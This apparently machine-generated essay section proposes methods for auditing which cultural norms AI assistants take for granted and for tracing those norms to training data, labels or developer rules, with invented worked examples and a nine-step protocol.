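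Two studies have come close to measuring what assistants take for granted. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* used requests for holidays and heroes that named no culture. Its results show which culture an answer assumes, but not whether the answer mentions the assumption. IssueBench does record something similar, by coding texts that mention only the good side of an issue as "only pro" and texts that briefly mention the other side as "mostly pro".

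With neutral wording, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts were "only pro" on 12 issues and "only con" on 24. The most one-sided positive texts were on subjects such as gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans. The most one-sided negative texts were on domestic violence, racism and the Holocaust. Few people would want an assistant to present opposition to domestic violence as one view among several, so a missing caveat is not always a fault.

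A direct measure of unmarked norms would go further, but so far it is only a proposal. An auditor would name a norm in advance, collect an assistant's answers to ordinary requests, and code whether each answer relies on the norm and, if so, whether it identifies the norm as one view. If *r* is the share of answers that rely on the norm and *f* is the share of those that flag it, the share that rely on it unmarked is

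*u* = *r*(1 − *f*).

In an invented case, 100 users ask an assistant what to write to parents who want them to move home. Norm A puts the user's own life first, and norm B puts duty to the parents first.

| | Answers that rely on it | Of these, flagged | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm A | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Norm B | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The other ten answers rely on neither norm. A leads B by 8 to 1 when answers are counted by position, and by 72 to 1 when only unmarked answers are counted. The assistant treats A as obvious and B as a view that some families hold.

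Suppose the company then retrains the assistant so that it flags A in 72 of the 80 answers. Now 64 more users would learn that they had a choice to make, but a measure of agreement would show no improvement because the assistant's position hasn't changed.

The figure for B is imprecise because it rests on only ten answers. If nine of the ten flag the norm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. To get a hundred answers that rely on B, the auditor would need about a thousand answers in total.

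Coders should count an answer as relying on a norm if its advice would stop making sense to someone who rejected that norm. "Don't apologise for having a life of your own" wouldn't make sense to a reader who puts duty first, but "ring them before you write" still would. Coders should leave out anything the user has already decided. If a user says she isn't moving home, they shouldn't count a letter that tells her parents so, only what the assistant adds, such as the advice against apologising.

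To count as flagging, an answer should at least describe the other view well enough for the user to act on it. A stock phrase such as "every family is different" is not enough.

Surveys are still useful here because they can show which norms people disagree about, such as whether children should learn obedience or independence. An auditor who chose norms from survey results would be less likely to pick only the ones that bother her.

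### Unequal hedging and the effort to hear the other side

An assistant might flag a norm rarely because it rarely flags anything. To check, an auditor can compare how it treats opposite requests. Suppose one user asks for help with a letter telling her parents that she won't move home, and another asks for help with a letter telling her employer that she is leaving to look after her parents. If the assistant adds a warning to 15% of the first kind of letter and 60% of the second, part of the 45-point gap may be justified, because giving up a job carries its own risks. So the auditor should separate warnings about money and health from remarks that question the user's priorities.

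Researchers have tried this measure on politics but, judging by the published tests, not on family norms. Anthropic's paired requests are one example, and IssueBench, which also asked models to write for or against each issue, is another. Even when told to write positively, GPT-4o-mini consistently added negative points on 77 of the 212 issues. The more one-sidedly positive its default texts on an issue were, the less often it wrote a purely negative one when asked (a correlation of −0.65).

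That result suggests also measuring how much effort a user needs to get a fair statement of the rival view. The auditor could score each conversation by the weakest prompt that produces one.

| What the user has to do | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first answer includes the rival view | 0 |
| Ask whether there is another way to see it | 1 |
| Name the rival view | 2 |
| Supply the reasons for it | 3 |

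"Fair" should mean that people who hold the view would accept the description as theirs. Anthropic sets a similar goal for Claude, but its test covers only a single response to each request. The score above is a proposal. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* gives some reason to expect high scores on questions of value. It found that telling models which culture to consider greatly improved their lists of holidays and songs, but improved their answers about values less.

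High scores would matter most for users who don't know that a rival view exists. They can't name that view, so an assistant with a score of 2 will never show it to them.

### Who codes the answers

All these measures depend on someone noticing the norm. A coder who thinks an adult's own life naturally comes first may read the advice against apologising as mere tact and record that the answer doesn't rely on a norm. A second coder with the same outlook would agree, so high agreement between them wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

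AI judges make this problem harder to see. Anthropic found that when grading for equal help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models are more consistent, as Anthropic concludes, but some of the human disagreement may have come from people noticing different things. Models may also agree because they share assumptions. On IssueBench, the eight models tested, from four developers, took very similar stances on nearly every issue.

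AI judges also have trouble distinguishing texts that leave out the other side from texts that mention it, a distinction an auditor needs. Röttger and colleagues checked their automated coder for IssueBench against 500 texts coded by people. It almost never confused texts for an issue with texts against it. Most of its mistakes were between "only", the label for texts that leave out the other side, and "mostly", the label for texts that mention it. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a related disagreement between graders. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them merely stated that the issue was complex and that people differ, while Claude gave such pairs lower scores.

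A better panel would include people who disagree about the norm. The auditor could use a short questionnaire to recruit some coders who put an adult's own life first and some who put duty to parents first, then have both groups code the same answers separately. Suppose the first group finds that 50 of the 100 answers rely on norm A, and the second finds 80. An average of 65 would hide the most useful result, that people who share the norm overlook it in 30 answers its opponents would dispute.

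The opponents could be wrong about some of those 30, since people who resent a norm may see it where it is absent. To check, the auditor can mix in some answers written to rely on A and others written not to, then count how often each group misses the norm or imagines it. People who put duty first should also decide whether the assistant has described their view fairly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports choosing graders this way, so for assistants' unmarked norms this too remains a proposal. The panel would cost far more than an AI judge, but the auditor could use it on a few hundred answers and then keep an AI judge only for norms on which the judge's codes match those of both groups.

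## Designing an audit that traces a norm to its source

A good panel of coders could establish that an assistant takes a daughter's independence for granted in 80% of its answers, but their count wouldn't show where the norm came from. To find that out, an auditor has to ask how the answers would differ if a particular source, or a particular set of labels, had been absent from training. If *u* is again the share of answers that rely on the norm unmarked, the effect of a source *S* in the training data *D* is

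*u*(model trained on *D*) − *u*(model trained on *D* without *S*).

A company rarely trains the same assistant twice, so someone usually has to train a second version on altered data to get a number for comparison. Deleting every advice column from that data would also remove general information about families, and that loss alone might change the model's answers. It is better to replace the columns with pages on the same subjects that don't assume the norm.

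### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | Whether a source's wording is in the training data, and how often | The training data |
| Memorisation test | Whether the model has learned particular wording | Only the ability to send prompts |
| Comparison of checkpoints | The stage at which the norm appears | Copies of the model saved between stages |
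| Influence estimate | Which documents probably contributed most | The model's internal numbers and the documents |
| Retraining with text added | What such text can do to a model | The model's internal numbers and some computing power |
| Retraining with text removed | What the text did do | The training data, a saved checkpoint, the training code and a lot of computing power |

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the open Olmo models. The tool finds stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents that contain each. For one model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in under five seconds. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that these documents caused the answer. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) adds that OLMoTrace joins overlapping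 matches, so a passage it highlights may not appear in full anywhere in the data.

A norm can also reach an answer without its original wording. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an Olmo model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Some of that difference is unsurprising because decisions take few words, but it suggests that matching phrases is a poor way to find where a judgement came from. An auditor who finds "setting boundaries" in ten thousand forum posts still has to read a sample to see whether the writers assume the norm, argue for it or make fun of it.

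Memorisation tests also work on closed models, as Waight and colleagues showed with phrases from Chinese state media. A model's failure to complete a phrase is only weak evidence that the phrase was missing from its training data, because models learn from a lot of text that they can't reproduce.

An auditor can compare checkpoints to decide which training stage to investigate. In the data for Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the main pretraining text, 6.3 in the example answers for fine-tuning and 4.5 in the preference data. An auditor who saw a political lean grow during fine-tuning would therefore start with the example answers. But pretrained models are bad at following instructions, so a norm that looks weak before fine-tuning may already be present but hard to elicit.

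Influence functions are an attempt to answer the causal question without retraining anything. For a document *d*, they estimate how much more probable an answer would become if *d* had counted slightly more in training:

influence of *d* ≈ ∇log *p*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*d*).

Each ∇ is a list of the adjustments to the model's internal numbers that would make that text more probable. *H*⁻¹ corrects for the training penalty being more sensitive to some adjustments than to others. A document scores highly if learning it moves the model in the same direction as learning the answer would. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, consider it impractical for trillions of tokens of training data.

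Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the procedure by training the model slightly towards an answer and slightly away from it, then checking which training documents it predicts better or worse. They still call finding the most influential data an open problem. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on an invented encyclopaedia, so the researchers knew which article supported each answer. Their method put the right article in its top ten 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best ordinary search.

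These attribution methods will probably do worse on norms than on facts, because a norm expressed across a million forum posts has no single correct source. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation. Such an explanation is a good way for an auditor to choose which text to remove in an experiment.

### Retraining

Only retraining measures the effect directly. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without training from scratch. The researchers take a saved checkpoint, alter the next batch of documents, continue training as the original developers did, and compare the result with an unaltered run. In one experiment, two Olmo models identified whom a pronoun referred to more accurately when the sentence fitted a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. Swapping the gender of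 pronouns in documents that mentioned those jobs reduced the bias in both models.

Nadkarni and colleagues also removed from a batch every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models learned fewer of these facts but still scored 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always guessed the most common answer, so they had evidently learned from other documents too. If removing the advice columns halves an assistant's reliance on a norm, the other half may likewise come from text that the auditor's search missed. A single retrained model is also weak evidence, because even runs on identical data gave different results, which the researchers attribute to the way training is spread over many processors.

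Adding text takes much less compute. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents in which institutions treat animal welfare as part of doing a job well. The documents never stated that anyone ought to care about animals, so compassion was an unmarked norm. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for one trained on compassionate answers to questions. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers, which may explain much of the difference. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, so an auditor who measures a norm straight after adding text may find an effect that wouldn't last into the finished product.

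*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changed pretrained models most when they came late in training. In finished assistants, however, spreading the documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining worked slightly better.

Training a finished assistant on new documents can damage it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models trained this way gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The paper proposes grafting, which trains the pretrained version on the documents and then adds the resulting changes in its numerical weights to the finished assistant. Grafting lowered the Harry Potter figure to 25%, but it sometimes weakened the intended behaviour too. On a large Llama model, the average score for that behaviour was 43 out of 100 with grafting and 75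 without it. An auditor who relies on grafting may therefore underestimate a source's influence.

### Who can run these tests

Outsiders can use all of these methods on Olmo, if they can pay for the computing, because its makers publish the data, checkpoints and code. The companies behind Llama and Qwen publish the models but not the full training data. Outsiders can train those models on more text and compare the pretrained and finished versions, but they can't search the original training data or remove anything from it. They can only send prompts to ChatGPT or Claude. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can search their corpora, retrain without a source, swap one set of labels for another or test intermediate checkpoints.

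The European Commission can now demand more. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act covers requests for documents, Article 92 evaluations and access to models, and Article 93 orders to correct problems, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

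A university or a charity can't use these powers itself. It can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and people who work with a provider can report one confidentially. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and an assistant that puts a daughter's independence first probably breaks no rule in the Act. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, which can name large sources but can't be searched for a norm.

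For now, an audit of a commercial assistant's norms depends on the company's cooperation. The company could run the auditor's searches itself, without handing over its corpus, and return the counts with a random sample of matching pages. It could also put the auditor's questions to its saved checkpoints. The auditor could check the counts by including searches for phrases whose frequency on the public web is already known.

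### An invented two-by-two experiment

Suppose a developer agrees to train four versions of a small assistant. Two learn from a large collection of advice columns and forum replies that put the asker's own life first, and the other two from neutral pages on the same subjects. Within each pair, one version is then trained on labels from the majority of labellers, who like answers based on the norm of putting one's own life first, and the other on labels from dissenters, who prefer answers that put duty to parents first. The table shows how often each version relies on the norm without flagging it.

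| | Majority labels | Dissenting labels | Effect of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the source text | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Without the source text | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Effect of the text | 25 points | 35 points | |

The text has an average effect of (25 + 35)/2 = 30 points, and the labels have an average effect of (15 + 25)/2 = 20 points. The text adds less when the labels already favour the norm. Its effect is 25 points with majority labels and 35 with dissenting ones, and the difference, 25 − 35 = −10 points, is the interaction.

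This matters to an auditor who can change only one thing at a time. Starting from the version with both influences, removing the text lowers unmarked use by 25 points, replacing the labels lowers it by 15, and doing both lowers it by 50. The separate effects add up to only 40 points, so testing one change at a time would leave 10 points unexplained. The gap arises because each influence partly makes up for the loss of the other.

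Part of the interaction follows from the formula for preference training, under which changing the labels multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed factor. Without the text, the majority's labels raise the odds from 30:70 to 55:45, a factor of about 2.85. With the text, the same factor would raise 65% to about 84%, a gain of 19 points instead of 25, which is an interaction of −6. Only the other four points suggest that the effects of the text and the labels overlap.

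Even those four points could be noise. With 400 coded answers from each version, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for each average effect and 9 points for the interaction. If results also varied between identical training runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin for the interaction would grow to about 18. Training each version five times, for twenty models in all, would reduce it to about 8.

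Neither the text nor the labels explain the 30% that remains when the text is removed and the labels are dissenting. Other parts of the corpus or the example answers might explain it. The audit also measures the labels' effect by comparing two groups with opposite preferences. To learn what the majority's labels do compared with no labels on the subject, the developer would need to train another version without any.

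### Three rival explanations

A 30-point effect would show that the text helped put the norm into the assistant's answers, but three simpler accounts could explain that effect, or the norm itself, without hegemony. The assistant may imitate whatever is frequent in its data. Training may favour well-supported claims, so that the assistant tracks evidence. Or the developer may have required the norm through written rules or a system prompt. The accounts predict different results in four tests.

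| Test | Hegemony | Frequency | Evidence | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two norms are equally common, but institutions back only one | The assistant takes the backed norm for granted more often. | No difference | The backed norm leads only if its backers have been reliable. | The norm in the developer's rules leads. |
| Compare questions of fact and of value | The leading group's view holds on both, most firmly on values. | Answers follow the corpus on both. | Answers follow the evidence on facts and favour neither side on values. | Answers follow the rules wherever the rules apply. |
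| Remove the system prompt | The norm remains. | It remains. | It remains. | It disappears, unless training also taught it. |
| Follow people whom the norm disadvantages | They adopt it and keep it. | No prediction | They adopt it only if they get good reasons. | No prediction |

Real norms are seldom equally common, so an auditor would have to invent a pair for the test of institutional backing, such as two customs in a fictional country about which child keeps the family home. In one set of documents, ministries, schools and newspapers take custom A for granted, while private people take custom B for granted equally often. Another set reverses the customs, to cancel out any appeal that either has in itself. All the documents should have the same style, because assistants learn to write in a calm, impersonal tone and might favour official text for its tone alone.

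The closest evidence is about how models weigh sources of factual claims in a prompt, not how they learn norms from training data. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims about fictional people, places and organisations, each with a named source. Eleven of the models preferred claims from both governments and newspapers to claims from private people and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference, which favours the frequency account. In exploratory work on training itself, Brazilek and Tidmarsh noticed that appeals to trusted institutions were especially good at increasing compassion.

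Models might also trust official sources because those sources are usually right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source's claims more often when the prompt said the source had usually been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already suggested that training could produce such trust. Yet in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), endorsements from verified sources overturned 45% to 88% of originally correct answers in seven of the eight models. An auditor could separate authority from reliability by giving the fictional ministries a poor record and the private individuals a good one. If the model still took the ministries' custom for granted, reliability wouldn't explain it.

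A follower of Gramsci could fairly object that the test holds frequency constant, when making a norm frequent is what institutions do best. A ministry can do this by filling a country's newspapers with its norm. If institutional backing made no difference at equal frequency, that would only rule out the idea that assistants defer to prestige. Institutions could still lead through volume, and the auditor would have to show that one group was responsible for it.

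Comparing facts with values is also complicated because training may filter out inconsistency more than falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, compared with the 50% expected from copying their frequency in the data. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth in the main experiments, although there was a slight preference for the truth over another kind of false rule.

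These models were tiny by current standards, and results from mathematics may not carry over to politics. But if the pattern holds more widely, a model could learn false claims even on a question of fact, if those claims are consistent with one another. An auditor should therefore include some factual questions on which the common errors agree with one another and some on which they don't.

Removing the system prompt is the easiest of the four tests. If the norm disappears, it came from the company's instructions. If it remains, the developer may still have used written rules to train it into the model. To find out, the auditor needs a checkpoint from before that training stage.

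The test on people is the most expensive, and it could most easily refute the Gramscian account. The norm of independence disadvantages parents who need care and can't pay for it. Gramsci's theory predicts that many of them will come to find it reasonable that their children don't move home to care for them. If they still think a daughter should come, they haven't consented to the norm, and frequency or command may explain the assistant's advice instead.

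### An ordered protocol

The cheap steps come first, so that an auditor can stop before paying for the expensive ones.

1. **Register the claim.** Before looking at any answers, the auditor writes down the norm, its main rival, the group that supposedly leads, what that group gains, who loses, and how large an effect would count. Waight and colleagues registered one of their experiments in advance.
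2. **Choose placebo topics.** Some should be subjects on which the same source writes a lot but has nothing to gain, such as the recipes in a newspaper that also runs advice columns. Others should be norms that serve nobody in particular, such as replying to invitations within a week. If removing the source changes the placebos as much as the norm, the experiment has only detected a general effect of changing the text.
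3. **Measure the answers.** Coders who hold the norm and coders who reject it both count unmarked uses, with and without the system prompt. If the assistant flags the norm as readily as its rival, there is no unmarked norm to trace.
4. **Trace the text.** The auditor searches for the position as well as the wording, and records who published it. If the writers share neither an interest nor a leader, the claim has lost its leading group. For state media, the auditor could start from the articles that Li and colleagues have already labelled by level of state control. Only about half of these are distinct, because the corpora keep copies from different crawls, so a removal experiment has to delete every copy.
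5. **Find the stage.** A norm that first appears during fine-tuning points to the example answers or the developer's rules. That would count against a claim that the web supplied it.
6. **Test the cause.** The developer runs the two-by-two experiment several times and puts every version through the same later training. If neither the text nor the labels change unmarked use more than they change the placebos, neither of them carried the norm.
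7. **Test the backing.** The auditor runs the experiment with invented customs. If institutional backing adds nothing at equal frequency, any claim that assistants defer to prestige has to go.
8. **Test uptake among the people who lose.** One group gets ordinary help from the assistant and another gets equally practical help without the norm. Months later, both groups advise a friend in a similar position. If their advice is the same, the assistant hasn't won consent. Even a positive result may be small. If the source text raises unmarked use by 30 points, and one in twenty people who receive such an answer adopts the norm, the text has changed the minds of 1.5 users in every hundred.
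9. **Check the gain and the concessions.** The auditor looks for something the group gave up to win these people over, and for evidence that their agreement protects its position. Without both, the audit has traced a norm to its source but hasn't found hegemony.
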